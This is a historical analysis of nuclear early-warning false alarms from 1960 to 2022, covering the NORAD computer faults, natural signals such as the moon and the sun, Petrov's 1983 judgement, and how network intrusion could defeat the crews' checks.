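The incident continued for about half an hour because the posts were still trying to find out where the missiles on their screens were coming from. Hart and Goldwater describe "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called the Threat Assessment Conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but a conference at that level also set off precautions. Pacific Command prepared its flying command post for take-off. The aircraft left after NORAD had declared that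 there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. During the conference, according to Budura's paper, Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles.

Blair's claim of eight minutes fits the 1980 timeline less well than the 1979 record. On 3 June, SAC had doubts within moments, and NORAD's formal finding came after roughly half an hour. The claim that superiors removed the crews from duty both times also fits poorly with *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, in which Zbigniew Brzezinski told Carter that the staff at every command center had "performed well" and followed their instructions on 3 June.

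### The same fault three days later

After 3 June, NORAD installed a program meant to recognise the error if it happened again. It then ran its computers in the same arrangement as before, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the new program did not catch the error immediately. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and a few seconds later 2,020 missiles appeared at the Pentagon's alternate post.

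Two minutes after the first false display, SAC again sent its bomber crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a Missile Display Conference. According to Budura, NORAD dismissed the warning about a minute later, and the conference ended a minute after that. False numbers kept appearing, and SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reported that no call reached the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, but GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, lists one for that day. The White House's version is more likely to be right, since Brown and the senators do not record one either.

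Of the four major alarms, this was the only one that NORAD officially dismissed within about three minutes. Conditions were unusually good because the crews had seen the same fault three days earlier, NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and officers could compare displays over a permanent phone link. The episode shows how quickly people can dismiss a false warning when they already suspect the cause, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar fault.

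### Repairs

Hart and Goldwater single out four corrections, including NORAD's new display of outgoing messages and SAC's order to check the direct sensor data before alerting its bombers. NORAD added programs that tracked each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. It also changed the line checks to a format with no fields for missile numbers, and added an alarm that would sound in its command post if the system sent a message containing such numbers.

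NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, a standard method of detecting transmission errors. The sending computer treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division, and a different remainder means that something changed along the way. The check can catch a chip that alters digits after the sender's calculation, but it would not have caught the test data of November 1979, which entered the system before that calculation.

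According to Budura's paper, the new rule appears to require medium or high confidence from NORAD, or direct data from the satellites, before SAC prepares its bombers. If the satellites were out of action, data from the Pave Paws radars would do. These confidence levels are closer to Global Zero's "no, medium or high" than to Marsh's low and high. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Brzezinski also told Carter that NORAD's commander had given an assessment of "no" in every false alarm since 1960. The rule should prevent some unnecessary alerts, but the bombers would lose time in a real attack if the direct data arrived late.

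To stop another test reaching the live system, NORAD built a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, at a cost GAO put at $16 million. The Defense Department completed the approvals in under two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. Until the chip problem was solved, NORAD ran its warnings through a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, but its crew lost some displays that helped them assess an attack in detail.

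The repairs dealt well with the two known faults but did not end false reports. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) told Congress that the system was still reporting false events and that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those of other commands. This difference could complicate the crews' most useful check, comparing one post's display with another's, because a disagreement could mean either that one display was wrong or that two working computers had handled the same data differently.

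### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story from these false alarms appears in the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff who later became secretary of defense. The National Security Archive reprints the passage. Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at 3 a.m. to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Before calling President Carter, Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets. Odom called again and said there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

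The National Security Archive dates the story to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, because that alarm lasted from about 2:26 to 3:00 a.m. in Washington. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD analysts saw the false attack of 1979 at 3 a.m., which would be 5 a.m. in Washington if UPI means Colorado time. The number 2,200 also looks like one the faulty chip might have produced, although 250 does not. Three calls would also fit more easily into half an hour than into the six or eight minutes it took to dismiss the 1979 warning.

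Newspaper reports from 1979 leave open whether Brzezinski was called on the night of the November alarm. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) reproduces an account in which Pentagon officials said the alert had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. That would rule out a call, but the National Security Archive thinks the officials may have been hiding it from reporters. An earlier call to Odom could have added to the confusion. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that the Pentagon woke him a month before the November alarm with a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story many years later and could have combined details from different nights.

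This evidence makes June more likely, though far from certain. If Brzezinski got the call then, he was still preparing to call the president after officers at the command posts had strong doubts about the warning. If he got it in November, he came within a minute of calling the president during the six or eight minutes before NORAD dismissed the false alarm.

### Did the safeguards work?

Brown thought the events of November 1979 were reassuring on the whole. He told Carter that separate paths from the sensors had let people find the error, and that people could override the computers. The three alarms of 1980 made him more worried about the machines. He called the situation "very serious" but still trusted the people. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that the electronic part of the system had produced false information, that people had judged it correctly, and that the United States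 had not been close to starting a nuclear war.

The record supports much of this. No bomber took off in June, nobody called a Missile Attack Conference, and in each case officers found good reasons to distrust what they saw. They also learned between the alarms. Fighters took off in November, but NORAD kept them on the ground in June.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, was much less reassuring in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that these were "normal accidents", which a complex system will produce sooner or later however hard its operators try to prevent them. Officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if a political crisis had made them more nervous. Sagan thought officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes because they were reluctant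 to admit that parts of the command system were badly designed.

GAO's findings give his complaint about design some support. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had required NORAD to use a standard military computer that was poorly suited to processing warnings as they arrived. The computer had too little capacity, and NORAD had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning. NORAD's staff thought that equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980. GAO traced the false alarms themselves to faulty procedures and insufficient checks on outgoing messages. It also wrote that the alarms had "nearly caused an international crisis", a far more alarming judgement than the senators'.

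Some officials were reluctant to look further. Brown told Carter in November 1979 that new rules for connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat, although NORAD went on testing until February and never reproduced the failure. In July 1980, Odom advised against a White House study of accidental nuclear war, warning that it might lead to debates about weaknesses in command and communications, "debates we cannot win" (Odom, 1980, *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*). Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was already worried about "complacency" in handling false alerts. But the new test facility, the independent engineers and the changes to SAC's orders show that officials did learn from the accidents, at least about the faults they had found.

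Sagan's point about politics is persuasive but hard to test. Relations between Washington and Moscow were tense in June 1980, six months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and crews still dismissed two false alarms. A direct military confrontation would be a harder test, because officers would have more reason to expect an attack and each side would be watching the other's forces closely. Reporters asked Pentagon officials in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond with an alert of their own. One official could only hope that the Soviet system had safeguards as good as the American ones.

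Blair's objection concerns the consequences of a crew's mistake. He argued that adding launch under attack to American war plans in the late 1970s weakened an older safeguard, the expectation that leaders would wait for confirmation of an attack or for the first explosions. In 1980, officers could reverse mistaken decisions about engines and command aircraft, but a president who had to decide within minutes would have much less room for error.

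### If the false attack had been consistent

The faulty chip produced an unconvincing attack. It displayed missiles that appeared and vanished, gave the command posts different totals, and reported impacts that had not happened. Without these contradictions, the crews would have lost two of their three clues that the attack was false.

A similar false warning had occurred in November 1979. Test data simulating a plausible mass attack appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, so crews could not dismiss the warning by noticing absurd numbers or different totals at different posts. But the data coming directly from the sensors showed no launches, and this clue, the most important one, was enough to raise doubts within about a minute.

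The absence of satellite detections was stronger evidence of a false alarm because the apparent attack was so large. If satellites missed one launch in ten (an illustrative figure), they would miss both of two missiles 1 percent of the time, and the chance of missing all of 200 missiles would be 0.1^200, which is effectively zero. This assumes each miss is independent. A broken satellite could miss all 200 at once, so it mattered that the crews also knew the satellites were working.

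In all four cases, the false data entered at NORAD or in its outgoing messages, so the direct satellite displays remained correct. A fault earlier in the chain, at a satellite ground station, could have put the same false launches on every post's displays, and the crews would then have had to wait for radar to expose the error.

Brown's strongest assurance to Carter does not cover a consistent false attack. Time quotes him saying that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on "ambiguous computer information", but such an attack might not look ambiguous to the crew, and they could have no quick way to discover that it was false. The president would still have to order a launch, and officers might still doubt that an attack made political sense, but neither safeguard would show that the missiles were not real.

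False alarms could also lead crews to miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that came after stray data. On 3 June, the officers had already dismissed several waves of missiles by the time the Pentagon's screens showed more. If some of the later missiles had been real, the officers might have spent minutes looking for another computer fault. Direct sensor data should have alerted them, if they were still paying attention to it. Brown was also worried about this, and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead crews to ignore a real attack. The senators thought checklists would be valuable under the pressure of an attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation. They left open whether training had taught the controllers when to rely on the checklist and when to use their own judgement.

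## Case records: natural signals and real launches misread

In the computer false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers soon had good reason to doubt the warnings because the sensors had detected no launches. Other false alarms begin when a sensor detects something real, such as the moon, sunlight or a test missile. Calling the sensor site is then much less useful, because the operators there see the same signal. The crew has to work out what the signal is, and the best evidence often comes only from tracking it for longer than the assessment window.

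| Date | What the sensor detected | Why it looked like an attack | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | The moon | Strong echoes on a new radar | No predicted impact points | No reliable figure |
| 23 May 1967 | Radio noise from the sun | Interference resembling enemy jamming | Observations of the sun | About 10 minutes |
| 3 October 1979 | Unknown, possibly an object falling from orbit | A track like a submarine missile's | No second radar confirmed it, and the impact time passed | No figure |
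| 14 March 1980 | Two Soviet missiles | One might have reached North America | Impact points in Kamchatka | 5 minutes from the start of the conference |
| 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Five apparent launches | One officer's judgement, which radar later supported | About 5 minutes for the judgement |
| 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | A path like a submarine missile's | Probably further tracking and a lack of other launches | Probably under 10 minutes |
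| January 2022 | A North Korean test missile | Early readings pointed towards the United States | Later readings | "Minutes" |

Of the times in the last column, only the one for March 1980 comes from a document written within a day of the alarm.

### The moon over Greenland

The radar station at Thule, in north-west Greenland, raised its alarm less than a week after it began operating. It was the first of the Arctic sites meant to detect ICBMs. Ray's Air Defense Command history, *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, describes four huge search radars there. Each sent out two fan-shaped beams, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and a computer estimated a missile's path from the echoes. Thule did not yet have a tracking radar to reduce false alarms and collect data on where a missile would land. Contractors finished one the following July.

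The best account is in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (1975), a history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Department of Defense. Echoes from the moon appeared in one of the beams and looked like a possible missile threat. But the computer predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Investigators later identified the source of the echoes, and engineers improved the filtering to exclude them.

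The moon is far beyond the range of these radars, but it can produce a misleading echo. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time *t* that an echo takes to return, using *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from the search radars' maximum range, about 4,600 km, returns in 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and the radar sends many more pulses in that time. If the computer matches the echo with the latest pulse, it will calculate a much shorter distance than the true one.

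At Thule's latitude the moon climbs by at most about 3.5 degrees an hour, so it would need around an hour to get from the lower beam to the upper one. This fits the report of echoes in only one beam, and it may explain why the computer could not work out an impact point.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Television Actuals* reviewed a television re-creation in which more than a hundred objects crossed the pole towards the United States, but the computers showed neither launch points nor impact points. *Reaching for the Moon*, also in Time, describes bombers waiting on runways while someone telephoned Holmes, the engineer who had managed the radar project, at home and told him about the signals.

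Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar indicated a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". The Defense Department's history doesn't mention this figure. If a display did show it, the computer may have been calculating how likely the echoes were to come from real objects, and these echoes did come from a real object, the Moon.

According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a NORAD officer named Slemon called off the alert after learning that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. That would have been a sensible reason for doubt, though it concerns Soviet intentions rather than the signal. The Defense Department's history also mentions the missing impact points, so that detail is better supported.

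None of these sources gives a reliable figure for how long the dismissal took. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace website, quotes a 1973 book that says officers took twenty minutes to identify the moon. But the book calls the radar "White Alice", the name of a communications network in Alaska, which makes its other details hard to trust.

### Radio noise from the sun

On 23 May 1967, a burst of radio noise from a solar flare interfered with the Arctic radars. The radars did not indicate missiles, but the noise resembled jamming, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming of the warning radars as a possible act of war. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues (2016), in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, calculate that the sun was low and in view of all three radar sites, with Thule especially well aligned. The burst was the strongest yet recorded at one frequency close to the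 radars' own.

The Air Force had a small team of solar forecasters inside NORAD's headquarters. Their centre had opened less than two years earlier with one forecaster and one observer. The team used observatory data to convince senior officers that the sun was probably causing the interference. They could do this quickly because a flare's light and radio noise reach Earth together, so an observatory can see the flare as soon as the interference begins. National Geographic reports that the team identified the cause after about ten minutes.

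The evidence for what the bombers did is limited. Knipp and colleagues rely partly on the memories of participants, some of whom co-wrote the paper, and on tributes to the forecasters' commander after his death in 2015. They conclude that bombers were ready to take off but stayed on the ground. Earth Magazine's *Space weather forecasters avert war* adds that no detailed accounts of each base's response survive, though some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway. The solar burst and its effect on the radars are much better documented than the military response.

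Sending up bombers is normally a reversible precaution, but the storm that caused the false alarm could also have blocked a recall if the bombers had taken off. Crews had orders to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall, and the storm was disrupting the radio frequencies that SAC used to reach them.

The sun could also disturb radars in Alaska, Greenland and England at the same moment, so trouble at all three sites was poor evidence of an attack. It can produce false targets too. In July 2002, a radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds" (displayed several incoming objects) after a solar flare, according to an Air Force weather history that Knipp and colleagues quote. Space weather forecasters had issued a warning about the flare, which gave a crew an immediate reason to doubt such a display.

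### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the bunker south of Moscow that monitored the satellites, judged the warning to be false.

The satellites watched the edge of the Earth instead of looking straight down, so that a rising missile would stand out against space and clouds and snow would cause fewer false alarms. Forden argues in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up that night in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. The system had been operating for about a year, and this may have been the first such alignment. His explanation fits the geometry well, but he cites no Soviet investigation to support it.

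Petrov gave several reasons for his decision in later interviews. His training had taught him to expect a massive American attack, and Forden quotes him as saying people "don't start it with only five missiles". Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says he also distrusted the satellite system. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes his decision as a "gut feeling" informed by experience of unreliable Soviet warning equipment. He was not certain, and he told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he knew "nobody would be able to correct my mistake".

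WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) reports that he checked readings from additional satellites, which also seemed to show an attack, and made his decision after five minutes. Those satellites may not have given him an independent view. According to Forden, the Soviet Union later put satellites into a different orbit, apparently to view the missile fields from a second angle and make sure that at least one satellite was free of glare.

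Other people's evidence supports only part of the story. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the false alarm public in the 1990s. But the account of Petrov's reasoning and the five minutes depends mainly on what he remembered years later.

Sources also disagree about what he told his superiors. The BBC writes that he decided not to report the launches, in breach of his instructions. According to Surf Wiki's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*, he waited for corroboration instead of immediately passing on the warning. Chatham House writes that he passed on the information as a false alarm. All three could be partly right if he refused to report an attack and then told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

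Chatham House explains that a report of a real attack could have led to a "preliminary command", which would have prepared the command system to carry a launch order. A political or military leader would still have had to give that order. Petrov's judgement therefore removed an important step towards a launch, but reporting an attack would not have obliged his superiors to launch.

Ground radar could have shown whether the attack was real, but not within the five minutes Petrov took. In Blair's timetable, American radars can detect a Russian attack 10 to 15 minutes after launch. If Soviet radars could detect American missiles about as early, they would have shown nothing after five minutes even in a real attack. Some accounts nonetheless list the lack of radar confirmation among Petrov's reasons for doubt. Physics Today reports that the radars showed nothing unusual, but this became strong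 evidence of a false alarm only some minutes later.

Petrov's argument about numbers was reasonable, since a few bright clouds could easily produce five false launches. But it was risky, because a decapitation strike of the kind Blair describes might also begin with only a few missiles. The argument would have failed, too, if more clouds had reflected sunlight. Forden thinks a report of hundreds of launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire its own missiles by mistake.

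His judgement is more impressive because the alarm came during what Forden and colleagues describe as a period of high tension between the Soviet Union and the West, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. The case is further evidence against Sagan's worry about political tension, though the two countries weren't in a direct military confrontation.

### A radar track off Oregon

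An object falling out of orbit travels at several kilometres a second, so a short section of its path can look like a missile's on radar. Odom (1979) writes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that in the autumn of 1979 the big warning radar in North Dakota reported such an object with "high confidence". The radar tracked the object accurately, but officers later learned that it was falling out of orbit.

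A few weeks later, on 3 October, Odom got a call at 4 a.m. to join a Threat Assessment Conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had produced a high-confidence report that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land in the sea about 280 km off the coast. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called a further conference to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer did not do so because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

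Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He told Brzezinski that the White House could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line at once, but that they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

The cause remains uncertain. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* says the radar mistook a space object for a missile. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object look "less probable" as the cause. Investigators had found no malfunction either, and the software was supposed to distinguish falling objects from missiles. Odom thought the cause might never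 be known. The radar was an old model that Pave Paws would soon replace.

These two alarms show that the phrase "high confidence" is ambiguous. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander needed reports from more than one type of sensor before expressing high confidence in an attack. Mount Hebo reported high confidence from a single radar, which could have meant only that the equipment was working and had followed a real object, not necessarily a missile. A senior officer who joined the call late could easily confuse the two meanings.

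The duty officer's two reasons for doubt also differed in strength. The second radar's failure to detect the object was useful evidence only if that radar should have detected it. The lack of an impact at the expected time was better evidence, but it came too late to be much help in a real attack, since a missile aimed at an American command post would have destroyed the post by then.

### Missiles going somewhere else

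Sometimes the sensor correctly reports a missile and the crew has to work out whether it is heading toward them. On the evening of 14 March 1980, American sensors detected two launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Soviet launches there were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile, the range of paths it might follow, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), a memo written the next day, gives the times. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. At 9:32, NORAD and the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference, and the president's command aircraft began to taxi. The conference ended five minutes later, when officers established that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

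Odom thought the officers had quickly sorted out "anomalies" in their displays. He wrote that they might have avoided the conference, but that calling it was prudent. The crew's total time must have been more than five minutes, but he does not say how long after the launches the conference began. He had reason to describe the White House's part favourably, since he was responsible for some of it. But he was on the call within a minute, and his memo is the most precise record of any alarm in this group.

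A missile's destination is hard to predict while its motors are burning, because its range depends strongly on its final speed. Ignoring the atmosphere and the Earth's curve, a missile that stops burning at speed *v* and climbs at 45 degrees travels a distance of

*d* = *v*²/*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 3 km a second, the distance is about 920 km, and at 4 km a second it is about 1,630 km. A missile accelerating at 50 metres per second squared gains that extra speed in 20 seconds. Until the motors stop, then, the computer has to allow for a wide range of possible targets. Once they stop, gravity largely determines the path, and a short period of tracking can narrow the range considerably.

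The same problem arose in January 2022, when North Korea tested a missile with a manoeuvrable warhead. Lillis, Starr and Liebermann report in *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US* (CNN) that the first readings suggested a threat to the Aleutian Islands or the California coast. NORAD and US Northern Command dismissed them within minutes, and the missile fell in the sea between China and Japan. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile expert, told CNN that sensors at an awkward angle may show a missile going up without showing its direction.

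The early readings may still have disrupted air traffic. At around 2:30 p.m. local time, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped some departures on the West Coast for about 15 minutes. It was then 7:30 a.m. in Korea, which is when CNN says the launch took place. Controllers also diverted some aircraft in the air, and some controllers wrongly called the order a national ground stop. NORAD insisted that it had issued no warning and that the aviation agency had made the decision. A Pentagon spokesman said that some early decisions "probably didn't need to get made".

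CNN's account depends partly on unnamed officials, and "within minutes" is too vague to compare with the three-minute deadline, but the grounding itself is well documented. People can take precautions based on an early assessment before the crew has finished checking the warning, and reversing those precautions may take longer than dismissing it.

The Norwegian alarm of 25 January 1995 involved a civilian rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to about 1,500 km and travelled away from Russia. According to Forden, Russian radar operators thought it was flying like an American submarine-launched missile meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. A single missile could therefore plausibly open a larger attack, a possibility Petrov left out of his argument about numbers.

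President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his "nuclear football", the device that let him consult his military advisers and follow the situation. Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack. This may be too strong, because activating the device opened a communications link but did not order a launch, and Forden himself thinks that Yeltsin's display must have shown no attack. He cites no record of the display and infers this from what Russian satellites could see. They were watching the American missile fields and would have detected a mass launch there. The satellites could not show that the rocket near Norway was harmless, but they gave Yeltsin reason to doubt that anything larger was following it.

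A notice of the launch had gone out in advance. A crew can use such a notice to explain a signal immediately, but only if it reaches them. American officials told Forden that a planned US–Russian centre for sharing warning data would only have helped to pass that notice on in 1995.

### What the crews needed to know

In most of these cases, a crew could have made a cautious provisional assessment within three minutes. The officers had some reason for doubt in 1960 and 1979, and in 1980 they knew that launches from the Kurils were common. Dismissing the warning with good evidence usually took longer, about five to ten minutes in the cases where times survive. In the computer alarms, the first doubts arose within a minute or so.

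Confirmation from a second kind of sensor would not have prevented every mistake. The Kuril missiles were real, so detections by both an infrared satellite and a radar would have been correct. Agreement between different sensors is good evidence that a missile exists, but the crew needs an accurate track to tell where it is going while its motors are still burning.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan worried that a Soviet missile test could coincide with a computer alarm. This was quite possible, since the Kuril launches came less than three months before the alarms of June 1980. The sensors would then have detected real launches while the computers displayed false ones, and the officers could no longer have dismissed the attack by pointing out that the sensors had detected nothing.

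A crew can prepare for some natural signals before they appear. Astronomers can calculate the positions of the sun and moon years in advance. Other specialists can warn of solar flares as they happen, list objects about to fall from orbit and pass on notices of rocket launches. If this information is already on the screen, the crew could perhaps check a signal against a likely cause in seconds. The team at NORAD in 1967 was useful largely because its members were already working inside the headquarters.

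This preparation helps less when nobody has anticipated the cause. Ray reports that the Air Force had asked for an Arctic radar system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere, but the moon still caused one in the station's first week. The 1967 solar burst came eight days after NORAD accepted a major upgrade to the radars, and the Soviet satellites were also new in 1983. New or recently changed equipment may be especially prone to unforeseen false alarms, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Mount Hebo radar was old.

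### Only alarms that ended well

No false alarm has ever led to nuclear war, so every case in this group ended with someone rejecting the warning or waiting until the danger had passed. These cases are therefore not a random sample of how well people judge warnings.

Even a random sample of seven alarms would prove little about the risk of disaster. If each alarm had a 35 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance of getting through seven independent alarms would still be about 5 percent (0.65⁷). The true risk was probably much lower, because several other people could have stopped most of these alarms from leading to disaster, but seven good outcomes cannot establish how low it was.

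Secrecy also affects which cases become known. The government released Odom's two memos about Mount Hebo in 2013, 34 years after the alarm, and Knipp and colleagues published their account of the 1967 storm 49 years after it happened. The North Korean launch became public within days, probably because the aviation agency had stopped aircraft at civilian airports. It is the most recent case in the table, but crews could have faced later ones that remain classified.

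The record cannot show how well crews would recognise a real attack, because no country protected by these warning systems has been attacked with nuclear missiles. An officer who dismissed every warning without checking would have been right every time. Petrov's decision was correct, but his argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack would have led him to dismiss one that began with five.

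## Network intrusion: what audits and expert assessments show

Crews could dismiss the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 because some of their displays were still correct. An intruder in the warning network might be able to corrupt those displays too. As far as published accounts show, no government has blamed a false attack warning on an intruder. Unal (2018) wrote in the Chatham House article *Cyber Armageddon* that states had not yet carried out a cyberattack on nuclear weapons systems. The lack of reported cases is only limited reassurance, because a government that found an intruder in its warning computers would have good reason to keep it secret.

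Concern about intrusion therefore rests on audits, official reviews and expert analysis. Most of the audits examined military computers outside the warning systems. They can show that skilled people might break in, but not how a warning crew would cope with an intrusion.

### How an intruder differs from a faulty chip

A random fault tends to produce contradictory warnings because it isn't designed to deceive. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles while the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). An intruder who understood the system could try to show every post the same believable attack.

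An intruder could also wait for a crisis, when officers would be more willing to believe a warning. By contrast, if crises took up 2 percent of the time (an illustrative figure), only about 2 percent of random faults would happen during one.

Hiding a real attack might be even more dangerous. If an intruder kept the first sensor report off the screens, the crew would have no reason to start checking.

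Discovering an intruder might also do harm, because a crew that knows someone has been in the network may distrust accurate data and could then dismiss a real attack. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, warned in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that commanders under cyberattack might "rapidly lose trust in the information" they received and find that trust very hard to regain. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, also cautioned in a report about both false warnings and lost trust.

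These possibilities are not equally likely. A nuclear-armed state would take a huge risk by making it look as if it had attacked, since the victim might fire back. Hiding an attack or damaging the crew's trust would make more sense for a state planning a war. A third party might want to start a war between two others, but Unal thinks an operation against nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities", which rules out most groups. An intruder who meant only to spy could also corrupt warning data by accident.

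### Which checks would still work

Most checks available in the assessment window rely on displays, communication links or software. Whether those checks still work depends on how much of the network an intruder has reached.

| Check | When it would still help | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing direct sensor data with NORAD's display | The intruder has altered only one of them | The intruder altered the data before the two paths separated |
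| Phoning another command post | The other post has sound data | Both posts have the same false data, or the line is dead |
| Calling the sensor site | Operators there can see the original signal | The site's own software is giving them false data |
| Looking for the launch on a second satellite | Only one satellite's data are false | Both satellites' data pass through the same corrupted software |
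| Error-detecting codes | A faulty part has changed the message | The intruder has created a false message in the correct form |
| Asking whether the attack makes sense | The false attack is absurd | The intruder has made it realistic |
| Asking about intelligence and politics | The information comes from outside the warning network | A crisis makes a real attack seem plausible |
| Waiting for radar | Radar data travel through separate computers | Satellite and radar data share corrupted software |

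Checking that a message came from the satellite ground station helps against an outsider, but not against an intruder already inside the station's computers.

According to the National Security Archive, commanders ended their precautions in June 1980 because the missile warning systems showed nothing unusual. If they had also suspected the sensor data, they would have learned much less from the absence of warnings.

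The deception would get harder as time passed. On Blair's timetable, an intruder would need to fake only satellite data to mislead the crew at minute 4. To maintain the deception until the president's decision at minute 17, the intruder would also have to fake matching radar tracks, either by corrupting the radar data separately or by controlling a computer that handles both satellite and radar data.

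The provisional assessment is therefore the crew's easiest judgement to corrupt, though a suspicious crew could still report low confidence on time. The crew would find it much harder to dismiss a false warning without the contradictions that helped in 1980. They would also need to know that satellite and radar data had travelled by separate routes before treating agreement between them as confirmation. Nobody can trace those routes in three minutes, so engineers would have to do it in advance and tell the crew what they found.

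### When the lines go dead

Officers may have to interpret missing data as well as false data. Two equipment failures show how difficult this can be, though officials blamed neither on an intruder.

At about 5 a.m. one day in late 1961, lights at SAC's headquarters in Omaha showed that something was wrong with the Arctic warning radars. *4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington Star article (Fryklund, 1962), reports that officers immediately realised the Soviet Union might have destroyed the stations as its first move in a war. They tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, where NORAD was based, and found those lines dead too. Backup circuits were supposed to make this combination impossible, so it didn't look like a coincidence.

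General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered his alert bombers to the runways. The officers also had some reasons for doubt that did not depend on the dead lines. Intelligence had reported no Soviet preparations for an attack, and analysts thought the Soviet Union had too few missiles and bombers to attack without being destroyed in return. The links came back after slightly more than four minutes. The bombers kept moving as a precaution, and 12½ minutes after Power's order, half of SAC's force was ready to take off.

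The backup lines had all run through a single point. Ray describes two routes from Thule, an undersea cable and a radio link that had opened only that September. Both ended at Colorado Springs, which passed the radar data on to SAC. The routes were thousands of kilometres long and mostly separate, but a failure where they met could still disable both.

Accounts differ on what failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which dates the event to 24 November, attributes the failure to a telephone company's switch in Colorado. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* attributes it to an overheated motor at a relay station there. Fryklund wrote that officials would not reveal the exact cause.

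In the two later accounts, an American bomber near Thule also helped settle the question by radioing the radar station and learning that there had been no attack. Fryklund doesn't mention the bomber and says the restored links settled the question. If the later accounts are right, the bomber was an excellent check because its radio did not use the broken lines. But it was there only because SAC kept armed bombers in the air, a practice the United States ended in 1968.

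Four minutes is longer than the three minutes Blair says a modern crew has. The officers in 1961 could have reported low confidence within three minutes, but they could not rule out an attack until a link returned or someone reached Thule. Power's precaution gave them more time. Fryklund writes that even if the bombers had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order, and that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm.

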